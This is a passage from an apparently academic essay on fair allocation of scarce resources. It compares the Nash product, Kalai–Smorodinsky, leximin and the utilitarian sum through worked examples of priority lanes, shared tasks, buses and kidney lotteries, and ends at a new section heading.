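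Each ratio reflects one type's preferences, and we could measure it by offering gambles. Type B users would accept up to a one-in-five risk of never getting in to get the allocation they prefer, since 4/5 × 0.75 = 0.6. Type A users would accept at most a one-in-six risk, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the benchmark is the permit scheme, type A's gains become 0.2 and 0.1, and they would accept up to a one-in-two risk of ending up with that scheme. The product is then higher for the allocation they prefer. When two people disagree, the product is always higher for the allocation preferred by the person who would accept the greater risk to get it.

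Robbins could accept all these facts, because they concern what people choose. But the operator also decides by whose ratio is larger, which is some kind of comparison between people.

Baccelli's argument helps identify the kind of comparison involved. In the 1970s many theorists held that social choice must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial. The standard view today, which he attributes to Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond among others, is that such comparisons are enough to avoid dictatorship but not necessary, because the Borda rule and relative utilitarianism avoid it by relaxing independence instead.

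Baccelli agrees that these rules refute the old claim if "comparison" means only what the comparability classes record, but he thinks this meaning is too narrow. If each person has a cardinal scale, no permitted change to that scale alters the ratio between two of that person's gains. We can therefore compare these ratios between people without coordinating their scales. Full independence prevents a rule from using the ratios, but relaxing it allows this. Baccelli quotes Arrow's 1967 remark that irrelevant alternatives are potentially useful because "they may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

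A rule may compare something other than welfare in this way. The Borda rule compares how many outcomes lie between two others in each person's ranking, which Baccelli classes as other personal data. His revised claim is that every non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the Pareto principle compares either people's welfare or some other data about them. His main examples are Borda and relative utilitarianism, and he says a similar analysis applies to Nash's rule "albeit within limits".

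Fleurbaey and Hammond had anticipated a claim like this and doubted that it was very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli answers that choosing a dictator requires comparing only people's names, which the ban on dictators already excludes. An operator can use the revised claim to ask what her rule compares and whether that is a fair basis for deciding. If she uses the product, she has to justify giving equal importance to equal proportional gains over this benchmark. Facts about what people would risk don't justify that by themselves, any more than facts about brain activity would justify the utilitarian sum.

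### Threats and tiny gains

Sen objected in 1970 to treating bargaining solutions as a guide to justice. Workers who would otherwise starve may accept terrible wages because their bargaining position is weak, but their agreement doesn't make the wages fair.

Suppose an employer and a worker can produce £100 a day together, and each cares only about money. If neither can earn anything without the other, the product of their gains is highest when each gets £50. If the employer can earn £60 a day without this worker, while the worker still has nothing to fall back on, we maximise w × (40 − w), where w is the wage. The wage falls to £20, although the worker does the same job and produces as much as before. Moulin points out that, under the product, people always benefit from raising their own benchmark.

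Elokda and colleagues are more favourable to bargaining. They describe New York's 73 years of argument over congestion pricing as a negotiation that might have ended sooner if the city had aimed for the highest Nash product. They also cite a theory that moral principles evolved as social contracts that maximise the Nash product. This may help to predict what people will accept, but accepting an outcome doesn't make it fair, since Sen's workers would also accept their wages.

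His objection is strongest when the benchmark is the status quo. For road traffic, Shilov and colleagues suggest measuring savings relative to uncontrolled traffic, partly because a policy that leaves everyone better off than they are now is easier to adopt. But using the permit scheme as the benchmark preserves an advantage that type A users may never have deserved. If the benchmark is that nobody gets in, all users have the same fallback, and the operator can defend it as an equal starting point without claiming that people would be equally well off there.

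A second objection, made in *Bentham or Nash?* (Ng, 1981), is that a barely perceptible change for somebody very badly off could outweigh enormous changes for everyone else. Suppose a policy changes three people's gains from (0.01, 100, 100) to (0.05, 50, 50). The product rises from 100 to 125, so the policy counts as an improvement even though two people lose half their gains.

The lack of a common unit in which 0.04 is small and 50 is large is a weaker defense of the product than of maximin. Using the product requires that each person's own gains have meaningful sizes. If full service would bring the first person a gain of 100, then 0.04 is tiny by her own standards, and an operator can see that without comparing her to anyone else. This doesn't affect the product, because the only fact about her that enters it is how far she is from the benchmark.

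### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people, the efficient agreement at which both get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. The two companies sharing a shop could gain at most 30 and 70. If they use b for 21/26 of the year and c for the rest, they gain about 16.2 and 37.7, which is 54 per cent of the maximum for each. Maximising the Nash product gave them 17.5 and 35.

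Changing a company's unit changes its gain and its largest possible gain by the same factor, so this solution doesn't need a common unit either. Moulin notes that under both solutions, each of n people gets at least 1/n of their largest possible gain.

The solutions differ over Nash's fourth condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace it with a monotonicity condition. Suppose one person's largest possible gain stays the same, but for every amount that person might get, the other can now get at least as much as before. Then the other person shouldn't end up with less. In the first two rows of this table, the product violates this condition. The other two rows use Moulin's example of two people who share 10 grams of each of two vitamins. At first both absorb both vitamins equally well, and then we learn that the second person absorbs only half of one of them.

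| Gains available, including mixtures | Nash product | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) | 75 and 75 | 75 and 75 |
| (0, 100), (100, 70), (100, 0) | 100 and 70 | 77 and 77 |
| (0, 20), (10, 10), (20, 0) | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| (0, 15), (10, 10), (20, 0) | 10 and 10 | 11.4 and 8.6 |

The second person has better opportunities in the second row than in the first row, but the product gives them 70 instead of 75, which is a good reason to doubt Nash's solution. The last row is a reason to doubt the alternative. The equal division (10, 10) is still available, but the second person gets less because their best possible result, which nobody was going to choose, has become worse. A patient who lost vitamins for that reason might reasonably object.

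Hall and colleagues regard both solutions as deliberate, limited ways to relax independence. The Nash product depends on one extra outcome, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution also depends on everyone's best possible gain. The operator then has to decide which possibilities to include, much as she does when scaling everyone's utilities from zero to one.

### Is it a trade-off between fairness and efficiency?

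Moulin calls the product a "sensible compromise" between the utilitarian sum and egalitarianism. In one of his examples, five colleagues share a radio with five stations. Two of them like one station each, which nobody else likes. The other three are more flexible, and each likes a different pair of the remaining three stations. If we measure gains by the hours that people spend listening to something they like, the three functions give these results:

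| Function | Listening time for the two | Listening time for the flexible three |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0 | 2/3 of the day |
| Nash product | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Leximin | 2/7 | 2/7 |

Moulin thinks the flexible colleagues deserve some reward for being easy to please, but not if it leaves the other two in silence.

Elokda and colleagues prefer to say that the Nash product expresses fairness and efficiency jointly. They consider it misleading to say that it strikes a good trade-off between the two. Trading one off against the other would require measuring total welfare and inequality, and neither can be measured unless utilities are comparable.

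The proof of Nash's solution gives them some support. When we measured the companies' gains in units of 17.5 and 35, the chosen agreement had the highest possible total and gave both companies the same gain, so there was no trade-off between the total and equality. In dollars, the same agreement gives the second company twice as much as the first, and its total of 52.5 is below the 70 that c would bring. Someone who thinks dollars are the right common unit can therefore call the agreement a compromise, as Moulin can when the unit is hours of listening. Without a common unit, there is no fact about how much efficiency the companies gave up.

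But "jointly fair and efficient" also overstates what the theorem proves. Pareto efficiency doesn't require comparable utilities, whereas the fairness of the product depends on the choice of benchmark and on treating equal proportional gains alike. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that in many single allocations, maximizing the product means assigning the resource at random, regardless of most differences between people. Today's urgency counts only when it can be compared with the same person's urgency on other days.

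## Adding up over people, time and chance

An operator who weighs a person's urgency today against that person's urgency on other days is judging a series of allocations. She has to combine results across people, periods and possible outcomes. Engineers usually add up the results over time, average them over chance, and combine them across people with a welfare function. They still have to decide at which step to apply the welfare function.

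The order makes no difference to the utilitarian sum, weighted or not, because sums and averages can be taken in either order with the same result. It can matter a great deal for other welfare functions. Suppose a coin decides whether Ana or Ben gets something worth 1. Each has an expected gain of 0.5, so the lowest expected gain is 0.5 and the product of the expected gains is 0.25. Once the coin has landed, one of them has gained nothing, so the lowest actual gain and the product of the actual gains are both 0.

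### Four criteria for a task done twice

Hall and colleagues distinguish four criteria. The operator can apply the welfare function to what people expect or to what actually happens, and she can do so in each period or to each person's total over all periods. She averages the results over chance if she uses what actually happens, and adds them up over periods if she works period by period.

In their example, two people have to get a task done twice. Each time, either one person does it alone and bears a burden of 10, or they split it and each bear a burden of 8. The operator follows maximin, so she wants to minimize the largest burden. The table gives the scores of four policies, where lower is better.

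| Maximin applied to | Split both times | Take turns, Ana first | Toss a coin each time | Toss once for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs in each period | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual costs in each period | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected totals | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual totals | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two coin tosses give one person both tasks half of the time, a burden of 20, and each person one task the other half, a burden of 10, so the average is 15. Under the utilitarian sum, splitting scores 32 and every other policy scores 20, whichever criterion we use.

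Splitting the task is best only if we look at actual burdens in each period. But each person's total burden is 10 if they take turns and 16 if they split the task. An operator who splits it must therefore think that a light day can't make up for a heavy one, even for the same person. That is plausible if a heavy day means going without food, but not if it means a slow drive to work.

Using expected costs in each period is odd in a different way, because taking turns scores 20 if Ana goes first but only 10 if a coin decides who goes first, although the two people alternate in both cases. This criterion also treats one toss and two tosses as equally good, as do expected totals. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 paper on automated allocation, uses discounted expected totals.

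We have reason to prefer one toss to two only if we judge by actual totals. An operator who uses them may have to remember what has happened, because who should do the second task depends on who did the first. Hall and colleagues show that she needs to remember only each person's accumulated cost.

The Nash product multiplies people's gains. In a single period, this gives the same ranking as adding the logarithms of those gains, but the rankings can differ when we add up over several periods. Suppose the products on two days are 1 and 9 under one plan, and 4 and 4 under another. Adding the products favours the first plan by 10 to 8. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying them, which favours the second plan by 16 to 9.

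### Spare buses for a city and a suburb

Hall and colleagues also compared the four criteria in a simulation of a bus operator with 13 buses and two zones. Six buses normally serve the city, three serve the suburb and four are spare. City demand switches at random between moderate and high, while suburban demand stays the same. Buses sometimes need a day of maintenance, so all four spares aren't always available. Each zone's gain is the total waiting time that the spare buses save its passengers, and Hall and colleagues treat these gains as fully comparable.

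A bus takes an hour to complete its route, so passengers wait 5 minutes on average in the city and 10 in the suburb. One extra bus cuts the average wait by about 0.7 minutes in the city and 2.5 minutes in the suburb. It saves more total time in the city only if the city has more than 3.5 times as many passengers. Demand in the city was high enough that maximizing the utilitarian sum meant sending more of the spare buses there.

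Over 1,000 simulated runs of seven days, maximin narrowed the gap between the zones, but in different ways:

| Maximin applied to | What the operator did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gains, by day or in total | Favoured the city on busy days and compensated the suburb on moderate ones | Near equality in a typical week, a large gap if the city was busy all week |
| Actual gains each day | Gave the suburb more buses on the city's busy days | Equality every day, but lower gains for both zones over the week |
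| Actual totals | Kept track of each zone's gains and made up for shortfalls | A much smaller final gap in both kinds of week |

In a week when the city was always busy, the suburb never got the moderate days that would have compensated it. An operator who used actual totals could respond, because she knew how far the suburb had fallen behind.

However, the simulation compares zones, and a zone's gain depends on how many people live there. If 1,000 city passengers each save one minute and 100 suburban passengers each save ten, both zones gain 1,000 minutes, but someone who cares about the worst-off passenger wouldn't consider that equal treatment.

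### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism leaves no room for fair lotteries. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain the objection with two patients, Ana and Ben, who have an equal claim to one kidney. A planner can toss a coin for it or give it to Ana. If the outcome is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, the toss will turn out exactly as well as giving it to Ana, however the coin lands. A principle called state dominance then implies that the two options are equally good. But many people think the planner should toss the coin, because that gives Ben a chance. Harsanyi assumed that society's preferences follow expected utility theory, which implies state dominance, so anyone who agrees with Diamond apparently has to reject that assumption.

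Broome replies that we should describe the outcomes more fully. Getting the kidney after a fair toss is different from getting it because the planner picked you, so the two options no longer lead to equally good outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson think there is some truth in this, but point out that we still need to say how to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction.

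They explore another answer, that a chance may be worth more to people than expected utility theory allows. If an even chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient and the kidney itself is worth 1, tossing the coin gives a total of 1.2, so even a planner who adds up utilities should toss it. They argue that this answer works best with a theory that lets people care about chances for their own sake.

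A planner who applies maximin to expected gains agrees with Diamond, since the lowest expected gain is 0.5 with the toss and 0 without it. If she applies it to actual gains, she is indifferent, because one patient gets nothing either way. But a planner who looks only at expectations can miss bad results. In the task example, tossing a coin each time gives each person an expected burden of only 10, yet half of the time one person does everything. According to *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025), Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that agreement between people matters only after the uncertainty has been resolved.

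A planner who values fair chances also has to count the chances people have already had. If the coin lands in Ana's favour and the planner considers only the future, a second toss seems better than giving Ana the kidney, because it again gives her and Ben an even chance. The same would be true after every toss, so a planner who ignored the chance Ben had already had would never hand over the kidney.

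### Plans that are remade before they finish

Automated systems often plan several periods ahead, carry out the first step, take new measurements and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Hall and colleagues warn that its results can be unfair even when each plan is fair over its whole horizon.

In the task example, suppose the system plans two days ahead and assigns the task to Ben today and Ana tomorrow. Ben does it, and the next morning the system plans two days ahead again. It faces the same problem, so it assigns the task to Ben that day and Ana the next. If this repeats, Ben does the task every day, even though every plan gives both people a total of 10.

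Hall and colleagues found this pattern in a model of households that share a power grid. The maximin plan gave one household no grid energy in the first few steps and compensated it later. If the system carried out only the first step of each plan before making a new one, that household might never get any. In another test, they reduced the capacity of a power line for six hours. The maximin and Nash product plans spread the burden over all the households, while the utilitarian sum left nearly all of it with the households behind the line. When the system kept remaking its plans, maximin put a larger burden on the worst-affected household than the utilitarian sum did. Total cost was also 13 per cent higher under maximin than under the sum, and 4 per cent higher under the Nash product.

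A record of what each household has already borne should help, since without it the system would be solving the same problem every day. But Hall and colleagues regard it as an open question how to guarantee fair results over time when plans keep changing.

### Comparing one person's days

Adding Ana's gain on Monday to her gain on Tuesday assumes that both are measured in the same unit. She can supply that unit by saying how she would trade a place in the lane on one day for a place on the other. But she makes that judgement at a particular moment, and she may judge the trade differently later.

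Economists who study people with changing preferences usually judge a plan by the preferences a person had at the start. Caliendo and Findley (2014) report in *Commitment and Welfare* that critics think this is unfair to the person's later selves. The paper shows that the initial preferences are consistent with a Pareto criterion covering all the selves, provided the person makes enough decisions, sometimes as few as three. Even so, we can't use the Pareto principle to weigh one self's gain against another's loss.

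If we reject a common unit for the two days, we face cardinal non-comparability again, with days in place of people. Suppose two plans give Ana these gains:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Sum | Sum if we double Tuesday's numbers | Sum if we halve them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan K | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Plan L | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |

Which plan has the larger sum depends on the unit used to measure Tuesday's gains, but Plan L has the larger product whatever the unit. The argument for multiplying different people's gains therefore also applies to one person's gains at different times. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Baqaee uses methods from bargaining theory to derive a rule of this kind from four axioms. The rule evaluates a plan by a weighted geometric average of the utility in each period instead of the usual weighted sum.

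A product over time is hard to use when people sometimes get nothing. One day without a place in the priority lane would reduce a user's product to zero, however often she got in on other days. The rule suits water or electricity better, because everyone can get some every day.

### Discounting at different rates

People often care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. The standard model multiplies each period's utility by a discount factor once for every period of delay. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out that this combines many motives into one number. A planner might want to give some of these motives more weight than others. For example, she might count Ana's doubt that she will still be commuting next year but not Ana's impatience.

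Different discount factors also make the utilitarian sum harder to apply. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each loses $1 million in the year of the work and earns $6 million a year afterwards. Alice counts each year two thirds as much as the year before, and Bob counts it one third as much. The table shows the value of each plan in millions of dollars.

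| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand the hotel at once and Bob doesn't want to expand it at all, but the total is highest if they wait two years. After two years, the hotel looks the same as it did at the start, so a planner who restarted her discounting at that point would again decide to wait two years, and she would keep postponing the work. To carry out the best plan, she needs to keep track of how much time has passed.

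The total also depends on how we compare Alice with Bob. A steady $3 million a year counts as 9 for Alice and 4.5 for Bob, only because Alice is more patient. We could instead describe each plan by the steady yearly income that the person finds equally good, so that $3 million a year counts as 3 for both. The total is then highest if they wait three years, at 6.14 compared with 6.11 for two. Both methods give the owners equal weight, but they apply the weights to different quantities.

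### Whole lives and the person who is worst off now

Suppose Al was born rich and wasted his money, while Bill was born poor and saved, so that Al is now poorer than Bill. Whether a planner who favours the worst-off should help Al depends on whether she looks at the present or at whole lives. Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, proves that she can't always help whoever is worst off from now on if she also accepts the Pareto principle for lifetime utilities and time consistency, which requires that if two plans are identical in their first period, their ranking doesn't change once that period is over.

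The proof needs only two people with the same preferences. Each values consumption in proportion to its amount and counts each period half as much as the one before. Consuming a fixed amount in every period from the second onward is therefore worth as much to them as consuming that amount once, in the first period.

| Plan | Bill's consumption | Al's consumption | Lifetime values |
|---|---|---|---|
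| No transfer | 0, then 10 | 20, then 0 | 10 and 20 |
| Transfer to Al | 0, then 8 | 20, then 2 | 8 and 22 |
| Equal start, Bill has a little | 8, then 2 | 8, then 12 | 10 and 20 |
| Equal start, Bill has nothing | 8, then 0 | 8, then 14 | 8 and 22 |

1. After the first period, Al is the worst-off, so the planner prefers the transfer. By time consistency, she must prefer it from the start.
2. The last two plans give the same lifetime values as the first two. By the Pareto principle, she must therefore prefer the plan that leaves Bill with nothing after an equal start.
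3. By time consistency, she must still prefer it after the first period. But Bill is now the worst-off, and helping him means choosing the plan that gives him 2.

Miyagishima drops the requirement to help whoever is currently worst off, because it ignores the past. He replaces it with a version of Hammond equity that applies only when each person's consumption is constant from the beginning. Together with continuity, time consistency and the weak Pareto principle, this leads to maximin over whole lives. The planner measures how well off each person is by the constant consumption they would find as good as their actual life, including the past. Without the transfer, these levels are 5 for Bill and 10 for Al, so the planner does not make it. If Bill could look forward to 30 in every later period, his level would be 15 and she would help Al.

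This rule doesn't compare people's utilities, but it treats two people with the same constant consumption as equally well off, whatever their needs. It also counts how much Al consumed but not why. Miyagishima's reason for the rule is that Al is responsible for his choices, yet the rule would treat him the same way if he had spent his money on an operation. A clinic may also have good reason to look at the present when a patient is in severe pain, since having been comfortable last year doesn't make the pain milder.

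The utilitarian sum avoids the conflict between equity and time consistency because it doesn't give priority to the worst-off. Miyagishima reports Stéphane Zuber's theorem that if everyone has the same discount factor, a continuous welfare function that ignores the past and satisfies the strong Pareto principle and time consistency must be additive. If discount factors differ, no function meets all these conditions, which fits the case of the hotel owners.

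### How long to remember past shares

Even if the past matters, a planner has to decide how much of it to count. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare having no memory, having a full memory and letting the memory fade. In the fading version, the planner updates each person's record after every allocation:

new record = γ × old record + latest gain

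Here γ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0, only the latest allocation counts, and if it is 1, the planner remembers everything.

They use the example of a latecomer. Suppose a planner has one item to give away in each period, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Alice is alone for ten periods and gets ten items, and then Bob joins. A planner who applies maximin to their records would give Bob the next several items in a row:

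| γ | Alice's record when Bob joins | Items Bob gets before Alice gets another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 |

Kumar and Yeoh think that a full memory may be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was absent. Their practical reason for letting the memory fade is that a full record keeps growing, so a learning system has to deal with ever more possible situations. With γ at 0.9 and gains of at most 1, a fading record cannot exceed 10.

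But fading doesn't distinguish a latecomer from someone the planner passed over ten times. If Bob had been waiting all along, he would have a strong claim to all ten items, yet a planner with a fading memory would still give him only five before Alice got another. If Bob is a latecomer, the planner could instead start his record at Alice's level and keep a full memory for everyone who was present.

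Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological evidence that people are more forgiving of unfairness in the distant past. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) ran small experiments about scarce medical resources in an imaginary epidemic, and likewise found that people's preferences depended on earlier allocations. But Bob may reasonably deny that his claim weakens just because others have forgotten it.

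### When helping the worst-off raises the total

In the cases so far, today's allocation affects who is owed something tomorrow, but not how much good tomorrow's allocation can do. In the model in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025), it affects both. In each period a planner can help a fixed number of people. Those she helps tend to gain welfare, and everyone else tends to lose some. A "Rawlsian" policy helps the people with the lowest welfare, while a "utilitarian" policy helps those for whom help makes the biggest immediate difference.

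They prove that the Rawlsian policy produces average welfare growth at least as high in the long run, under three main assumptions:

- People who are better off gain at least as much from help, and lose no more when they go without it.
- The highest and lowest possible gains and losses are the same for everyone.
- The planner has enough resources to prevent everyone's welfare from sliding below zero.

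Suppose there are four people and the planner can help only one at a time. A badly-off person gains 10 with help and loses 3 without it, while a well-off person gains 14 with help and loses 1 without it. A badly-off person needs help 3/13 of the time to break even. If all four are badly off, they need 12/13 of the planner's time, so she has just enough time for all of them to break even.

Help makes a difference of 13 to someone badly off and 15 to someone well off, so the utilitarian policy ends up helping the same well-off person every time. That person gains 14 per period and the other three lose 3 each, for an average gain of 1.25. Under the Rawlsian policy, everyone eventually becomes well off. Each person then gets help a quarter of the time, and the average gain is 14/4 − 3/4 × 1 = 2.75. The average is higher only because people who wait lose 1 per period instead of 3.

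In simulations by Wu and colleagues that took people's starting welfare from a US income survey, the Rawlsian policies did worse than the utilitarian ones at first but overtook them after a few hundred periods. Wu and colleagues chose the effects of help and neglect rather than taking them from the survey, so the results don't show how long this would take in a real welfare programme.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If no policy can stop people's welfare from collapsing, the utilitarian policy does at least as well in the long run. The utilitarian policies did better in simulations where better-off people lost more from neglect, and the two kinds of policy did equally well where everyone lost the same amount.

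The "utilitarian" policy is also short-sighted, because it maximises only the immediate gain. A planner who wanted the largest sum over all periods would prefer the Rawlsian policy here, even if she gave the worst-off no special moral priority. Wu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, choosing people at random gives the same long-run average as the Rawlsian policy, though in their simulations it took longer to reach that average when the planner could help only one person at a time.

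## One repeated allocation solved under each welfare function

In the example with two types of user and a quarter of the slots, nobody joins late, discounts the future or becomes worse off by waiting. The operator can therefore judge each user's treatment by long-run gain alone, which lets us work out by hand how each welfare function divides the slots.

### Three divisions of the same slots

Type A users, who make up half the population, have an urgency of 2 every day. Type B users have an urgency of 3 on half of days and 1 on the rest. Let a be the fraction of days on which each type A user gets in, and b the same fraction for type B. The operator can serve a quarter of all users, so

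a/2 + b/2 = 1/4, or a + b = 1/2

A type A user's long-run gain is 2a. Type B users are rushed on half the days, and b can't exceed one half, so the operator can give them all their slots on rushed days. Their long-run gain is then 3b.

1. The utilitarian sum is highest when 2a + 3b is highest. Moving a slot from type A to type B loses 2 and adds 3, so type B users get every slot. The rushed type B users are a quarter of the population, which exactly fills the lane.
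2. Leximin raises the lower of the two gains as far as possible. Since any slot given to one type comes from the other, the gains must end up equal. Solving 2a = 3b gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.2.
3. The Nash product for one user of each type is 2a × 3b = 6ab. If two numbers have a fixed total, their product is highest when they are equal, so a = b = 1/4.

| Rule | Days type A gets in | Days type B gets in | Long-run gains of A and B |
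|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 25% | 25% | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0% | 50% | 0 and 1.5 |
| Nash product | 25% | 25% | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Leximin | 30% | 20% | 0.6 and 0.6 |

The allocation that maximizes the sum is very sensitive to the recorded numbers. If the operator had written 1.9 for a rushed type B user instead of 3, type A users would get every slot.

### One day at a time or the whole sequence

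If the operator maximises the Nash product separately each day, the size of anyone's gain makes no difference, as with the two people sharing a machine, so she gives everyone the same one-in-four chance. This is the same as random selection, so the long-run gains are again 0.5 and 0.5.

Type B users then get in on an eighth of all days when they are rushed and another eighth when they aren't. Moving the second eighth to rushed days adds 2 × 1/8 = 0.25 to their gain, which brings it to 0.75. Type A users lose nothing, because type B users are rushed on different days and can in effect trade slots with each other. If one is rushed on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each has a slot on the other's rushed day, a swap helps both and leaves the number of cars in the lane unchanged. In a large population, the operator can do this for everyone by admitting half of the rushed type B users each day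 and none of those who aren't rushed.

Deciding who should benefit from this improvement requires comparing type A with type B, although the improvement itself does not. The operator could let type A users in on a third of days and type B users on a sixth, using only days when they are rushed. The gains would be 0.67 for type A and 0.5 for type B, so the whole improvement over random selection would go to type A. Leximin shares it equally, and the Nash product gives it all to type B. A defender of the Nash product can say that the improvement comes from rearranging type B's own slots. Type A users might answer that they would rearrange theirs too, but they have no quiet days.

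### The long-run Nash problem

Elokda and colleagues state the problem for any number of users and resources. With one resource, let fᵢ(u) be the share of days on which user i has urgency u, and pᵢ(u) the probability that the user gets in on such a day. If getting in is worth rᵢ before we multiply by urgency, the user's long-run gain over never getting in is

Gᵢ = rᵢ × (the sum of fᵢ(u) × u × pᵢ(u) over all levels of urgency u)

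The operator chooses the probabilities to maximise

w₁ log G₁ + … + wₙ log Gₙ

The average number of users she admits can't exceed the lane's capacity. The weights wᵢ are positive, and they are all equal unless some users have stronger rights of access than others.

Elokda and colleagues prove that the solution has three main properties, provided that more people want the resource than can have it:

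- Everyone gains, because a single gain of zero would make the whole product zero.
- Each user's most urgent days come first. Anyone who sometimes gets in at one level of urgency always gets in on their own more urgent days.
- Scale doesn't matter. If two users differ only in that one has urgency numbers ten times as large, that user's long-run gain is also ten times as large, so both do equally well by their own standards.

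We can also read the solution as a test that the operator applies each day. Admitting a user today raises the objective in proportion to

wᵢ × rᵢ × today's urgency / long-run gain

She admits users for whom this ratio is above a common cut-off, turns away those below it, and may admit some of those at it. In the example, the ratio is 2/0.5 = 4 for type A, 3/0.75 = 4 for a rushed type B user and 1/0.75 = 1.33 for a quiet one. The cut-off is 4, so she never admits quiet type B users.

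The solution doesn't always give people equal numbers of slots. Suppose we replace type B with users whose urgency is 9 on one day in eight and 1 on the others, so that their average is still 2. The operator would admit the new users on all their urgent days and give the remaining slots to type A, because another slot on a non-urgent day would raise the new users' gain by a smaller proportion than it would raise type A's. The new users would get in on 12.5 per cent of days, for a gain of 1.125, and type A users on 37.5 per cent, for a gain of 0.75. The new users would still prefer a quarter of the days, which would give them 1.25.

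### Ten times the urgency

Now suppose the operator writes down 20 instead of 2 for type A users, who make all the same choices as before.

| Rule | Days type A gets in, before and after | Days type B gets in, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0% and 50% | 50% and 0% |
| Leximin | 30% and 6.5% | 20% and 43.5% |
| Nash product | 25% and 25% | 25% and 25% |

After this change in the record, the sum gives every slot to type A, on the assumption that a slot does a type A user almost seven times as much good as it does a rushed type B user. Leximin also treats the recorded numbers as accurate, and it treats everyone who never gets in as equally well off. Type A users then need few slots to be as well off as type B users, so leximin gives them few, and solving 20a = 3b gives a = 0.065.

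The Nash allocation stays the same, since type A's ratio is still 4 (now 20/5). An operator who uses the product doesn't need to know whether 2 or 20 is correct, but she must believe that the answer shouldn't affect who gets in.

In an example from Hall and colleagues, a server sends video to three people over a wireless channel and divides a fixed amount of power among them. If one person's signal weakens, each unit of power gives that person fewer frames per second. Maximising the sum moves power to the people with better signals. Maximin moves it to the person with the weak signal, however inefficient that is. The Nash product keeps the power equally divided as long as nobody has reached the full frame rate. The person with the weak signal therefore does worst under the sum and best under maximin. This is the reverse of the result for type A, because each unit does this person less good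 instead of more.

The scale used for utility can also distort judgements about how well a system works. Engineers often calculate a "price of anarchy", which compares the welfare that results when everyone acts in their own interest with the highest welfare possible. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives an example in which rescaling one player's utility changes this measure if welfare is the sum of utilities, but not if it is the Nash product. An engineer who used the sum could make the same system look better or worse by changing the unit of one player's utility.

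### The highway study

Elokda and colleagues apply the three approaches to their highway, whose priority lanes have room for 1,800 of the 9,000 morning commuters. They divide the rush hour into ten 15-minute intervals, with 180 priority places in each, and everyone wants to leave in the ninth. The model assigns a disutility of 1 for each interval a commuter leaves early, 4 for leaving one interval late, and 8 for using the ordinary lanes. A priority place in the ninth interval therefore saves 8, one in the eighth saves 7, and so on down to 0 in the first. A place in the tenth saves 4. The model multiplies these amounts by the commuter's urgency that day.

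The commuters form four equal groups with different urgency processes but the same average urgency. One group has an urgency of 2 every day. Another has an urgency of 9 on one day in eight, so its urgency on the other seven days must average 1.

If the operator maximises the Nash product separately each day, every commuter gets the same 2 per cent chance of a place in each interval. The savings across the ten intervals add up to 40, so everyone's long-run gain is 0.02 × 40 × 2 = 1.6. Everyone is already better off than with no priority lanes.

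Maximising the long-run product does considerably better. The group with rare but very urgent days gives up most of its places in most intervals and gets more places in the eighth and ninth. The group with constant urgency gives up some places in the seventh, eighth and ninth intervals and gets more in all the others.

A single trade shows why both groups can benefit. To a commuter with constant urgency, a place in the ninth interval is worth 2 × 8 = 16 and a place in the fifth is worth 2 × 4 = 8. Suppose this commuter trades one place in the ninth interval for three in the fifth, which are worth 24 in total. The other commuter, whose urgency varies, gives up the three places on quiet days, when they are worth about 4 each, and uses the place in the ninth on a very urgent day, when it is worth 9 × 8 = 72. In our two-type example, type A users had nothing to gain from such trades because all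 the slots were alike.

Under the utilitarian sum, the group with constant urgency gets nothing, because every morning enough commuters in the other groups have an urgency above 2 to fill the priority lanes. Elokda and colleagues suggest that if urgency reflects how often people are late, the utilitarian sum punishes commuters who are always punctual. Those commuters would also have a reason to exaggerate their urgency. This is one argument for a token market that can reach the long-run Nash allocation without anyone reporting urgency to the operator.

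The study assumes its urgencies, and its result for the sum depends on giving all four groups the same average urgency. If we recorded the constant group's urgency as 20, its 2,250 members would take every place worth having. Elokda and colleagues would regard the two assumptions as equally arbitrary, since the commuters would make the same choices under either. But their argument is convincing only if there is no other evidence about which number is right.

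### When the need really is greater

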